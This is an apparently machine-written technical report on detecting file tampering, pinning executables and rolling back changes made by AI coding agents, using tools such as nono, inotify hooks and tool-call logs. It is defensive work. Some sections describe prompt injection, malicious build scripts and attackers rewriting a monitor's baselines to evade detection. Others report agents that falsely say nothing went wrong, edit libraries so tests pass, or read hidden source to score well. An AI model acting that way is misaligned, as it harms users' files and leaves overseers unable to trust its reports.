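# Detecting file tampering, pinning executables and rolling back changes when AI agents work on a computer

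## What can go wrong with an agent's files, and what the three controls do

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files and run commands, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor have millions of users. They commonly run on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so an agent can overwrite or delete nearly anything the user could. It may do so by mistake or because someone else has gained control of it.

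Three controls address this problem. File integrity monitoring compares files with an earlier record of them and reports the differences. Pinning stores a program's fingerprint at its first use and blocks the program if the fingerprint later differs. Rollback restores files to an earlier state. All three ideas predate language models; system administrators had a free tool for integrity monitoring in 1992. But those administrators were guarding system files that seldom had a good reason to change, while agents routinely change files as part of their work.

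### A short session

The model can access files only through a separate program called the harness. The model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. Depending on its settings, the harness may ask the user for approval first. The user starts the harness in a particular directory, the workspace, where the agent is allowed to work.

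Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first has the harness run `npm test`, and three tests fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits `auth.ts`, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it reports the fix in plain text with no further tool calls, which ends the session. Larger tasks can take hundreds of tool calls.

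The harness's log records only one file change in that session. The agent reads and edits files through built-in tools, where the harness's own code opens the file, so the harness has the path and the new contents. The command `npm test` instead goes through the shell tool, which passes a line of text to the operating system's command interpreter. The `npm` program then runs whatever the project has defined as its test command, which may start other programs, write temporary files or empty a directory. The harness receives the printed output, but no record of these file changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither the user nor the agent can reliably work out a command's effects on files from its text.

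The shell tool also widens the agent's access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* (November 2026 version) lists what the product can access: files in the workspace, files elsewhere with the user's permission, and any command the user could run. Commands give it by far the most access. Unless a sandbox (an operating-system limit on which files a command may use) is switched on, the workspace limits the built-in tools, but shell commands that start there can also use files outside it.

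### What a hash shows

Monitoring and pinning both depend on hashes. A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from the contents of a file of any practical length. This report uses "hash" to mean a SHA-256 hash, which has 256 bits and is usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The web tool *SHA-256 Hash Generator* gives a hash for the text "hello world" that begins `b94d27b9`. Capitalizing the "h" produces an entirely different hash, which begins `64ec88ca`.

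Two properties make the value useful as a fingerprint. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government specification for SHA-256, any change to the input will very probably change the output. It is also computationally infeasible to construct an input that matches a given hash, or to find two inputs that share one. (The 2015 edition left the technical specification as it was.)

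Longer fingerprints are much harder to forge. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, their report on the 1992 monitoring tool, estimated that an attacker who tries one alteration after another needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts to match an n-bit fingerprint. On a workstation of the time, forging a 16-bit checksum for a 47-kilobyte login program took 0.42 seconds, while forging a 32-bit one took four hours. The same formula gives 2²⁵⁵ attempts for SHA-256, or roughly 6 × 10⁷⁶, so for practical purposes two files with the same SHA-256 hash have the same contents.

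A hash mismatch shows only that the file's contents differ. Finding out which lines changed requires a copy of the old file. The hash also doesn't show which person or program wrote the new version, or whether the change was a repair or sabotage. In the session above, the hash of `auth.ts` changes when the agent fixes the bug, but it would also change if the agent had added a back door. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a draft from 2012, similarly says that a monitoring tool can accurately detect that a system file was replaced without establishing whether an attacker or a routine update replaced it.

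A match also doesn't prove that nothing went wrong. A file that changed and then changed back between two checks has the same hash at both. A program that was already malicious when somebody first recorded its hash will keep matching. Reading a file does not alter it, so a password file that an attacker has copied still matches.

### The three controls

File integrity monitoring starts from a baseline, a record of the files' state at a time when their owner considers them sound. The baseline is usually a manifest that lists each file's path, hash and permissions. The monitor later recomputes the hashes and reports files that have changed, appeared or gone missing. Kim and Spafford saw that reporting would be the hard part, because people expect most files to change, and a long list of harmless changes makes the one that matters hard to find. The administrators they had in mind could at least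 concentrate on system programs, but in an agent's workspace the important files are often the ones that change constantly. Periodic comparison also detects a change only after it has happened, and neither prevents nor repairs it.

Pinning acts earlier, when a program is about to run. The harness, or another program outside the agent, computes the hash of the executable and compares it with a stored value, the pin. If the two differ, the program does not start. In a variant called trust on first use, the system accepts whatever hash it finds the first time, records it and rejects any different hash later. In 2012, NIST described similar security software that checks each application and library against lists of authorized ones and can restrict which versions may load. Pinning guarantees that the same bytes run as before, but it does not limit what those bytes do. An approved interpreter such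 as Python will still run a harmful script.

Rollback needs a snapshot, a stored copy of files as they were at one moment, which many products call a checkpoint. Claude Code, for instance, copies a file's contents before the model edits it, and the user can later return to that state. As of November 2026, Anthropic notes that a restore skips symlinked and hard-linked files (two ways of making one file reachable under several names) and that checkpoints cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases. Rollback is the only one of the three controls that can restore files, but it must have copied the right file beforehand, and somebody has to notice that a restore is necessary.

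Suppose the test command in the session had also overwritten `tools/format`, a small program in the workspace. A monitor would list the file as changed at its next check. A pin would stop the altered program from starting. A rollback would restore the old version if a snapshot included it. If the altered program had already run, someone would still have to find and reverse its effects separately.

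### Four cases

How useful each control is depends on what caused the change. Four cases are common, and each leaves the controls with less to rely on than the one before.

In case 1, an honest agent makes a mistake while attempting the task. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and removed the user's home directory, because "~" is the shell's abbreviation for that directory. In another, an agent copied the empty placeholders that Apple's iCloud had left on the disk and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. A snapshot made by the same kind of copying would have stored the same empty placeholders. Because the agent isn't trying to hide anything, the records of the three controls survive unless the accident damages them too.

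In case 2, an agent follows injected instructions using the harness's own tools. Somebody plants text in a project file, bug report or web page, and when the agent reads it, the model treats it as a request. This is usually called prompt injection. Every step is still a tool call, so the harness can log every request, although for a shell command it has only the command's text. The problem is that the agent makes the harmful edit with the same tool, account and permissions as the edits the user wanted. Case 2 also covers an agent that uses those tools against its user for its own aims, since that would pose the same problem.

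Case 3 is hostile code running with the agent's permissions. The model may have made no mistake. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a project containing a malicious dependency (third-party code that the project relies on). The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, a login credential for other machines, and alters the user's shell configuration. The harness logs an ordinary build command. If it takes snapshots only before its own edits, it has no copy of the configuration file from before the script altered it.

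In case 4 the attacker can also write to the monitor's own files, including its baselines, pins and snapshots. Kim and Spafford warned in 1993 that an intruder who can change the database can subvert the entire checking scheme. Once the stored hash matches the altered file, the next check passes. Case 2 or case 3 becomes case 4 whenever the records are stored where the agent's account can write to them, which is why it matters where the monitor runs. An accident can have a similar result. One Cursor user reported that the agent deleted the project's files and then crashed, and that the checkpoints needed for recovery were lost too.

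"Compromised agent" is the common term for cases 2 to 4, in which the agent's actions serve someone other than its user.

### What public reports record

Zhong and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of how agents misuse files, as groundwork for YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They gathered 290 public reports dated February 2024 to March 2026, excluding duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most were GitHub issues (205); the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

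They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone had demonstrated a path of attack, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define the labels for cause and impact. An agent then labelled all 290, so its labels could be compared with the manual ones on the first 100. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions as they went. The agent was therefore the first to label the other 190 reports.

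The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row below excludes reports where the relevant fact was unknown, so the denominator varies by row.

| Aspect | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Operation | overwriting 44%, deletion 39%, leak of secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project directory | 42% (system files 15%, user files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| Agent's reaction | carried on unaware 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
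| User's awareness | at once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Recovery | impossible 40% (total loss 23%, partial loss 17%), laborious 29%, easy 31% |

Overwriting and deletion together make up 83% of the operations. Both leave a difference that a monitor can detect and a snapshot can reverse, if the monitor and the snapshot cover the file. The 42% figure shows how often the file may not be covered, since a control confined to the workspace has no record of damage to the home directory or toolchain. A leak, however, changes no hash, and restoring the file does not make an exposed credential secret again.

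The 68% figure is a reason not to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In one report, the agent wiped a file's contents and then said there had been no problems. Users did far better, and most noticed the harm at once. But people can only report harm they have noticed, so these results may understate how much a monitor would add. The 8% of users who never noticed are in the sample because security researchers wrote up their cases, which were typically silent thefts of credentials.

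That selection affects every number in the table. The percentages are shares of published complaints and demonstrations, and nobody knows how many sessions led to neither. People are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than a small one they repaired, so 40% is probably too high an estimate of how often agent damage is permanent. The counts by product depend on how many people use each harness and where they complain, so they don't show which products are safer. Issue trackers are also noisy. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which drew on a separate sample, began with 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 as safety problems, about 3%.

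Of the 290 reports, 130 involve wrong actions by the model, 56 involve failures to follow the user's own instructions, and only 21 involve injected instructions. A report can count under several causes. Many of the 21 are researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability entries, which should be kept separate from actual losses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of 487 records, illustrates this distinction with two events from 2025. In July, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, with no documented harm to any customer.

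Prompt injection is even rarer when demonstrations are excluded. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in actual use. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker and two involved prompt injection. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents. On this evidence, someone setting up the controls for the first time should start with recovery from ordinary mistakes (case 1).

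There is less evidence on attacks, and it leans towards those that somebody caught. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched for malicious instructions rather than the damage they cause. It checked roughly 145 million issues, pull requests, comments and README files on GitHub for text that the site does not display to human readers but that an agent receives in full. It found about 44 attacks, or one in every 3.3 million items. The search did not cover instructions in visible text or anything outside GitHub. The attacks it found targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort issues, review code and run automated builds.

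## Choosing which files to watch and recording a baseline

A monitor can report changes only to the files in its baseline. Including every file the agent can write would be safest, but a JavaScript project may hold tens of thousands of third-party files, and every build rewrites others. The best basis for choosing which files to include is what happens after each one changes.

### What a change to a file can do

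Docker's *Workspace trust*, a page in the documentation for its agent sandboxes, lists what a sandboxed agent could modify as of late 2026: source code, configuration files, build files, git hooks, CI configuration, editor configuration, hidden files, scripts and executables. That amounts to the whole workspace, and by default the changes appear immediately on the user's own disk.

Many of these files do nothing until another program reads them. A git hook is a script that the version-control program git runs at set moments, such as when the user commits a change. A CI (continuous integration) workflow tells a server which commands to run when somebody pushes new code. An editor task can start when the user opens the project. If a sandboxed agent alters a hook and the user later commits outside the sandbox, the hook runs with the user's full permissions. Docker therefore advises users to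 treat the workspace like a pull request (a proposed change) from an untrusted contributor, and to review such files before committing, building or opening the project in an editor.

Sorting files by when a change takes effect gives four classes:

| Class | Examples | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source | `auth.ts` and its tests | When someone runs the program or its tests |
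| Files that other programs run | `.git/hooks/`, `Makefile`, `package.json`, `.github/workflows/`, `.vscode/tasks.json` | At the next commit, build or push, or when the project opens |
| Files that configure or instruct the agent | `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md`, `.claude/skills/` | When the agent next loads them |
| Generated files | `dist/`, `target/`, `node_modules/`, `__pycache__/` | When a program loads them |

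The user wants the agent to change source files, so a list of changed source files mostly repeats the task. Hooks, workflows and editor tasks are few and seldom change, so any change to them is worth checking. In a workspace, they most closely resemble the system programs that administrators guarded in the 1990s.

Docker's list has no separate entry for files that instruct the agent, which are mostly plain text. Yet an instruction that an attacker plants in `CLAUDE.md` can affect later sessions, because they load the file too. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that handles agent definitions like software packages. It records a SHA-256 hash for each definition and aborts the installation if the fetched text doesn't match the hash.

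The classes overlap. An agent often has good reason to edit `package.json`, which lists a project's dependencies, but the same file also defines what `npm test` runs. A file like this belongs in the stricter class.

The workspace isn't always the right boundary either, since much of the damage that Zhong and colleagues recorded was outside it. If a sandbox blocks writes outside the workspace, a baseline of the workspace is enough. Without a sandbox, the baseline should also include the user's shell configuration, global git settings and the agent's own settings in the home directory.

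### The method since Tripwire

The basic procedure for recording a baseline has changed little since Kim and Spafford described it in 1993. For the highest assurance, the administrator loads a clean operating system onto a machine with no network connection, in single-user mode so that nobody else can change the files. Kim and Spafford's program, Tripwire, scans the directories listed in a configuration file, writes the results to a database and displays a reminder to move the database to read-only media. The administrator also puts the configuration file and the Tripwire program on that media.

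The configuration file also determined which attributes Tripwire checked for changes. The string `+pinugsm12-a` made it report changes in permissions, inode number (the file's internal number on the disk), number of links, owner, group, size, modification time and two fingerprints, but not the time of last access. Ready-made templates covered common kinds of file. With the template for log files, Tripwire ignored changes in size, timestamps and contents but still reported a new owner or new permissions. Administrators could also leave a directory out entirely, or watch the directory without its contents. Some monitored the entire file system with a configuration consisting of a single `/`.

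Kim and Spafford preferred to choose in advance which events to record, rather than record everything and filter the report, because a general filter may remove interesting events along with the noise. The same approach suits a workspace, where a monitor could record every attribute of a git hook but only the existence of a build directory.

Several tools adopted the method. AIDE (Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment), which Linux Journal listed alongside Tripwire, also builds a database from rules in a configuration file and later checks files against it. Linux Pro Magazine's *Detecting Attackers with Tripwire* names Samhain and OSSEC as related tools.

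Tripwire stored only fingerprints of files because full copies would have taken too much disk space. Agent tools often store the contents as well, so the same baseline can be used to detect changes and undo them.

### How nono records a baseline

nono is an open-source program that runs an agent inside an operating-system sandbox. In its quick-start example, the agent can read and write the current directory and nothing else on the disk that matters to the user. nono had reached at least version 0.65.0 by late 2026, with 1.0 still to come. The steps below follow the source code of nono 0.47.0, and nono 0.61.1 still had the same modules for snapshots, exclusions and Merkle trees.

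1. Walk the tracked paths. nono visits every file and directory below each path it has been told to track, without entering directories through symbolic links (files that point to another path).
2. Apply the exclusions. nono checks each entry against the exclusion rules. If a directory matches, nono skips everything inside it.
3. Hash and store each file. nono computes the SHA-256 hash and puts a copy of the contents in an object store, where the hash serves as the copy's name.
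4. Build the manifest. Each entry has the four fields that nono 0.38.0 defines: hash, size, modification time and permissions. nono then computes one Merkle root from the paths and hashes and adds it to the manifest.
5. Write the manifest atomically. nono writes it to a temporary file, forces the data to disk and renames the file to `snapshots/000.json`. The rename happens in one step, so a crash cannot leave half a manifest under that name.

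By default, the walk is limited to 300,000 entries (files and directories) and 2 GiB of file contents, not counting excluded directories. If it exceeds either limit, it returns an error and nono saves no manifest. The walk checks each file's size before reading the contents, so a single 3 GiB video file prevents nono from recording a baseline. The error message suggests excluding large directories or turning rollback off. A program that uses the library can also remove either limit by setting it to zero.

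The error is better than a baseline that looks complete but covers only the first 300,000 entries. But it leaves the session with nothing to compare against or restore, and the calling program has to decide what to do next. A cautious setup would fail closed by not starting the agent until the baseline exists. Turning rollback off avoids the error but removes the protection.

nono continues the walk when it cannot read a file or list a directory. It logs a warning for an unreadable file, but the 0.47.0 code discards a directory error without a message. Because the baseline can be missing files without any warning, its file count is worth checking. In nono 0.46.0, the JSON output of `nono rollback show` includes the count for each snapshot.

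Files can also change during the walk. If a build is rewriting them, the manifest may combine the old version of one file with the new version of another, a state that never existed on disk. Tripwire's single-user mode avoided this problem. A developer can mostly avoid it by stopping builds and file-watching programs before the walk.

### A Merkle root for four files

Suppose the workspace contains only `auth.test.ts`, `auth.ts`, `package.json` and `tools/format`. H is SHA-256, ‖ means "followed by", and h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the four files' contents. The formulas are from nono 0.49.0.

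nono first sorts the files by path, so that the same files always give the same result. It then computes a leaf for each file from its path pᵢ and its hash hᵢ:

Lᵢ = H(00 ‖ pᵢ ‖ hᵢ)

It joins neighbouring leaves in pairs, and then joins the results to get the root R:

A = H(01 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)

B = H(01 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)

R = H(01 ‖ A ‖ B)

The leading byte is 00 for a leaf and 01 for a pair, so nobody can pass one off as the other. Including the path means renaming a file changes the root even if the file's contents stay the same.

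Now suppose that a test command overwrites `tools/format`, the fourth file. Its new contents have a new hash, which changes every value computed from it:

| Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | h₁, h₂, h₃, **h₄′** |
| Leaves | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ | L₁, L₂, L₃, **L₄′** |
| Pairs | A, B | A, **B′** |
| Root | R | **R′** |

Four of the eleven values change. Comparing R with R′ shows that something in the workspace differs, and comparing the two manifests shows that it is `tools/format`.

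A fifth file, `tools/lint`, would have a leaf L₅ with no partner, so nono would carry L₅ up unchanged and compute the root as H(01 ‖ R ‖ L₅). A new file that sorts into the middle of the list shifts the later pairs, so more values change.

This comparison doesn't need a tree, since a single hash of the whole sorted list would also change if any file changed. The usual advantage of a tree is that it can prove a file belongs to a snapshot without the rest of the manifest. For 300,000 files, such a proof needs at most 19 other hashes. nono keeps only the root, so it would have to recompute the intermediate hashes to produce a proof.

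The root is also only as trustworthy as its storage. The `verify` command in nono 0.46.0 recomputes the root from the manifest and compares it with the root stored in the same manifest. This catches accidental damage, but anyone who can rewrite the manifest can write a matching root into it. Because the root is only 32 bytes, it is easy to sign or to copy somewhere the agent cannot write. According to a comment in the 0.49.0 code, the root is intended to be signed with a hardware key.

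### When to take the baseline

Anything recorded in a baseline counts as normal, so the safest time to record one is right after downloading the project, before the agent or any project code has run. Installing dependencies can run scripts supplied by the packages, and opening the project in an editor can start its tasks. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites a Datadog analysis of code that trusted projects can run before the user's first prompt, so waiting until a coding agent has started may also be too late.

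At that point, however, the dependencies aren't installed yet, so the first comparison after installation would list thousands of new files. The user can avoid this by taking one baseline of the fresh download and a second after installing the dependencies, preferably in a sandbox. Almost all the differences between the two should be new files in the dependency directory, so a changed `Makefile` or a new git hook would stand out. The agent's changes are then compared against the second baseline, although it can't show that the packages themselves are safe.

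A fresh download can also contain harmful files. Git hooks are a partial exception, because cloning a project does not copy them. By default, a new clone has only git's inactive sample hooks, so any active hook was added later.

At the start of each session, nono records a new baseline, numbered 0, and keeps that session's snapshots separate from those of other sessions. This suits rollback, since users usually want to undo the latest session, but monitoring can miss changes from earlier sessions. If an agent alters the `Makefile` on Monday and nobody notices, Tuesday's baseline contains the altered version, and Tuesday's comparison shows no change.

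Files that other programs run and files that instruct the agent therefore need a second, longer-lived baseline, which changes only after someone has reviewed the differences. Tripwire had an interactive mode for this, which prompted the user about each changed file in turn. Kim and Spafford warned against automating the update too far, because they considered reviewing the update as important as reporting the changes. Review is manageable for a baseline of a few dozen files, but it would soon become a formality if people had to approve every source file that an agent edits.

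### What exclusions leave out

nono 0.64.1 starts with a short list of exclusions: `.git`, `.hg` and `.svn` (version-control data), `target`, `node_modules`, `__pycache__`, `.venv` and `.DS_Store`. Before the baseline, a quick scan in nono 0.55.0 looks for other large directories at the top level of the workspace. It excludes familiar names such as `dist`, `build` and `.cache`, along with any directory that has more than 10,000 files. nono then prints what it left out and names the options that put it back, `--rollback-include` and `--rollback-all`. As the documentation for nono 0.9.0 points out, the sandbox still applies to excluded directories, but the user cannot roll them back.

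The rules can exclude more than the user expects. The scan spends at most about one second counting each directory, and if the count has passed 5,000 when time runs out, it excludes the directory. A directory with 8,000 files may therefore be in the baseline on a fast disk but missing on a slow one. The filter in nono 0.40.1 also compares each excluded name with every part of the full path, so excluding `target` removes `src/target/` too. If the project is stored inside a folder called `target`, the baseline would be empty.

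The most serious omission from nono's default baseline is git metadata, because it includes the hooks. Excluding it is reasonable because a restore that mistook git's internal files for unwanted additions would delete them. But Docker warns that hooks don't appear in the output of `git diff` either, the command most developers use to review an agent's work. Someone who relies on the default baseline and `git diff` would therefore miss a changed hook.

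A small separate baseline fills the gap. It needs to cover only `.git/hooks/` and `.git/config`, whose settings can name programs for git to run. The following command records their hashes in a file outside the workspace:

`sha256sum .git/hooks/* .git/config > ~/git-baseline.txt`

Running `sha256sum -c ~/git-baseline.txt` later from the same directory reports any listed file that has changed or disappeared. It does not report newly added hooks, so the user should also compare the current list of files with the old one. The agent must not be able to write to `git-baseline.txt`, and keeping the file in the home directory does not guarantee that.

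Whether to watch dependencies is a harder choice. Tools exclude them because they are large and replaceable, but their code runs with every test. An agent that cannot fix a bug in the project might edit an installed library to make the tests pass. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, classifies unauthorized edits to installed libraries, the test harness and dependency files as violations of environment integrity. A baseline that excludes `node_modules` or `.venv` misses edits to the libraries inside.

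One compromise is to hash these directories without storing copies, which still detects changes but saves disk space. Another is to watch the lockfile, which lists each package's exact version and often its hash, and to reinstall from it when in doubt. Reinstalling replaces altered files but runs the packages' install scripts again.

Ignored files are those that a project's `.gitignore` excludes from git. Many are build output, but others are local settings such as `.env`, which often contains passwords and access keys, and git has no earlier copy to restore. The library in nono 0.40.1 applies the top-level `.gitignore` unless the calling program turns this off. The restore command in 0.46.0 turns it off, and according to a comment in the code, it must use the same exclusions as when the snapshot was created. Baselines from the command-line program therefore appear to include ignored files.

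If the baseline includes `.env`, the object store contains a copy of every secret in that file and needs the same protection as the original. Recording only a hash avoids this, but the file then can't be restored from the baseline. The rules for what a monitor covers should come from a file that the agent cannot write to. A `.gitignore` file is a poor choice because the agent can edit it, and an added line would remove files from the next session's baseline.

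Snapshots made for other purposes may omit files that a tampering baseline needs. TanStack, a maker of JavaScript libraries, documents portable sandbox snapshots that by default leave out `.git`, `node_modules`, `.env*`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` and several directories of agent skills. Those defaults may be sensible for moving work between machines, but a baseline made from such a snapshot would miss most of the files that instruct the agent.

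### Permissions and symbolic links

A file's behaviour can change while its contents stay the same. On Linux and macOS, for example, git ignores a hook unless the file is executable. Making an existing hook executable activates it without changing its hash. A baseline should therefore record permissions, at least for scripts, hooks and programs.

nono's manifest does so, and its comparison reports a change of permissions as a separate type. The Merkle root covers only paths and contents, however. If an agent makes `tools/format` executable, the manifests differ but R stays the same. A monitor that compares roots first and stops when they match would miss the change. The same applies to nono's audit-only sessions, in which the program can compute a root without saving a manifest. Adding the permissions to each leaf would close the gap.

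nono does not record a file's owner, as Tripwire did. In a workspace where the user and the agent share an account, the owner would rarely show anything useful.

A baseline can record two things about a symbolic link, the path it points to and the contents found there. nono 0.47.0 has no field for the path. Its test for regular files follows links, so nono treats a link to a file as a regular file and records the target's size and permissions. Replacing a file with a link to an identical copy elsewhere can therefore leave the recorded hash and permissions unchanged. nono creates no entry for a link to a directory. If someone replaces a directory with a link, the next comparison shows the directory's files as deleted.

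TanStack's snapshot capture instead stops with an error if it encounters a symbolic link or an executable file, and the documentation tells users to exclude scripts and hooks. This avoids skipping files silently, but it requires users to leave out the files that most need watching. For monitoring, it is better to record each link as a link, with the path it points to, and to hash the target separately if the baseline covers it. The monitor can then report a redirected link even when the old and new targets have the same contents.

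## Detecting changes and separating expected from unexpected ones

A baseline is useful only if a monitor can detect when the files no longer match it. The four common methods are receiving filesystem events as changes happen, scanning the files at intervals, comparing them before and after each of the agent's steps, and logging the model's tool calls. Each method catches changes that the others miss, but none shows whether a change was harmful.

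| Method | What it records | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live filesystem events | Each change to a watched path, whatever program made it | Other paths, changes made while the watcher is off, and usually the program responsible | Small per change, but a build can produce thousands of events |
| Periodic scans | Every difference from the baseline at the time of the scan | Changes that something reversed between scans, and the order and source of the rest | Reading every file, unless a filter skips some |
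| Comparison around each step | The net effect of each tool call, including shell commands | Changes reversed within the step, and effects outside the compared directories | Up to two scans per tool call |
| Log of declared tool calls | Requested edits, commands and reads, including failed attempts | What the programs that a command starts do to files | Very small |

### Live filesystem events

Most operating systems can notify a program when a file changes. Linux does this through inotify, which Cloudflare uses in Sandbox, its product for running code in isolated environments. A program that watches a directory in a sandbox receives a message when a file is created, modified, deleted or moved. Cloudflare also lists an event for changes to attributes such as permissions, which covers a git hook becoming executable.

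Claude Code can respond to file changes live through its `FileChanged` hook, a command of the user's choice that runs when a watched file changes. (These hooks are separate from git hooks.) According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the hook runs whether the built-in edit tool, a script or an unrelated program changed the file. The user has to list files in the working directory by their exact names, and a pattern such as `^\.env` would watch only a file with that literal name. Another hook can add paths during the session. `FileChanged` therefore suits a short list of important files, and it cannot stop a change.

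OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, as of June 2026, describes a similar feature for programs built on Codex, an `fs/watch` request that makes Codex send them the paths of changed files. Its stated purpose is to tell a program when to refresh its display. The messages cover files that another program replaced or renamed, which matters because many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. The messages don't include a file's new contents or the name of the program that changed it.

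inotify doesn't identify the responsible process either. Its queue can also overflow during a large build, in which case some events are lost and the monitor has to rescan. And an event doesn't prove that the contents differ. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a hook that corrects line endings in a data file. If the hook rewrites the file when there is nothing to correct, that rewrite triggers the hook again, and the loop never ends. A monitor should treat an event as a reason to hash the file.

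### Periodic scans, and why size and time are not proof

A scan needs no continuously running watcher, and it finds changes made while nothing was watching. But it has to read every file it hashes. At 1 GiB per second, hashing a 2 GiB workspace takes two seconds, which is acceptable once an hour but slow hundreds of times in a session.

To save time, scans commonly compare each file's size and modification time with the baseline first, then hash only the files where either differs. The operating system stores size and modification time separately from a file's contents, so the scan can read them without opening the file. Git uses this kind of filter to keep `git status` fast.

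A filter that uses size and modification time to decide which files to hash can miss changed files and flag unchanged ones. Replacing `<` with `>` in `auth.ts` reverses a comparison without changing the file's size. The write normally updates the modification time, but any program that can write the file can usually also set that time, as archive and copying tools routinely do to preserve original dates. Some filesystems also record times so coarsely that two quick writes can share one. A rebuild can give a file a new time but exactly the same contents, and the only consequence is an unnecessary hash.

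The shortcut works well for ordinary mistakes (case 1), because nobody is trying to preserve the old timestamp, but it gives much weaker assurance against a compromised agent. A reasonable compromise is to use the shortcut for source and generated files, but always hash the few dozen files that other programs run or that contain the agent's instructions. Hashing every file at the end of the session then catches changes the shortcut missed, except those that have already been reversed.

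### Comparison before and after each step

The harness can detect when each tool call starts and ends, so it can compare the files before and after each one. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that hashes the workspace before and after every call and keeps the differences. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes the same technique for training agents, where it is used to match file changes to the tool call that made them without interpreting the command. In the session from the first section, this would list every workspace file that `npm test` had changed.

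With the same 2 GiB workspace and hashing speed, two full scans add four seconds to each call. In the experiment by Bobadilla and colleagues, the median run had 8 tool calls with one model and 16 with the other, and the longest had 144. The scans would add about a minute to a run of 16 calls and nearly ten minutes to the longest. The size-and-time filter would reduce this delay considerably, but it has the weakness already described.

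The comparison covers only the directories that the harness hashes. Bobadilla and colleagues therefore run commands in a sandbox that confines them to the workspace and cuts off the network, so every lasting effect falls where the harness can detect it. Without the sandbox, a build script could edit the user's shell configuration (case 3) without changing the workspace. The comparison also does not show whether a command read or sent a file.

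### Logs of declared tool calls

Prempti checks an AI agent's tool calls before they run. The team behind Falco, an open-source security monitor for servers, introduced it as an experimental project in May 2026. A hook in Claude Code sends each proposed tool call to Falco, which compares the tool name, file path and command text with a set of rules. Prempti then allows the call, denies it or asks the user. It needs no administrator rights.

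Prempti's main limitation, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, is that it receives the tool calls an agent declares but not the system calls (requests to the operating system) that follow from them. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the commands `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, but no record of what the program does. CNCF recommends Falco's own monitoring inside the Linux kernel for that, and describes Prempti as a complement to a sandbox.

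Logs may also omit some tool calls. According to Anthropic's guide, a Claude Code hook that runs after the `Edit` and `Write` tools does not run after a shell command. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* says that Codex's equivalent hook covers simple shell calls but not all shell calls made through a newer mechanism. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a harness whose record of file states includes changes made with its editing tools but not the same changes made through the shell.

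Varun (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, shows how hard it is to fill that gap by reading commands. The study examined PAUSE, a system that interrupts a coding agent when it first asks to edit source code and gives it a plan. In 239 of 500 runs with one harness, PAUSE never recorded an interruption, yet 136 of those 239 runs ended with changes to an existing Python file. Varun searched the logs of the 136 runs for an action that could explain the change:

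- 14 runs contained a successful edit through the editing tool, on files that PAUSE's rules may not have covered.
- 75 contained a recognizable shell command for writing to a file that had changed.
- 22 more matched once the search included copy and move commands.
- 24 more matched once it included Python code that writes files.
- The last run used a program that worked out the file's path while running, so the full path never appeared in the text.

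These matches are only possible causes, because PAUSE's logs have no file hashes from before and after each command. The agent happened to read the same file in the same way before and after a shell command, and get different text, in only seven runs. Still, each broader rule found actions that the previous one had missed. A hash comparison would have found the changes without any rules about commands.

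Most edits go through the editing tools. Bobadilla and colleagues counted 1,989 calls to these tools, compared with 98 shell commands that the models declared as making lasting changes. In Varun's hashing experiment, all 15 runs that changed Python files made their first change with an editing tool. A log of tool calls is therefore a fairly complete record of an honest agent's edits. The log is least complete for changes made by hostile code that an ordinary command runs, and those are the most important changes to record.

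One clear advantage of the log is that it records reads. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, but instead read all 2,172 lines of the game's source code and got a perfect score. A clean rerun scored 46.91 out of 100. The file was unchanged, so a hash comparison could not have revealed that the agent had read it, but an audit of the session logs could.

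### Why a change is hard to classify

On some machines, a single rule is enough to separate expected changes from unexpected ones. Harden-Runner, from the security company StepSecurity, monitors servers that run automated builds. As of September 2025, StepSecurity's *Detect tampering of source code during build* says that Harden-Runner raises an alert whenever something overwrites a source file during the build. A release build should turn source code into a program, and it seldom has a good reason to modify that source. The alert includes the path and time so that someone can investigate.

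The same rule would be useless in an agent's workspace, because it would fire whenever the agent edited a file. Hashes do not separate wanted edits from unwanted ones, and the text of a command is not much more reliable. Bobadilla and colleagues note that `rm` changes nothing if the file doesn't exist, while a Python script can write files even when nothing in the command suggests it.

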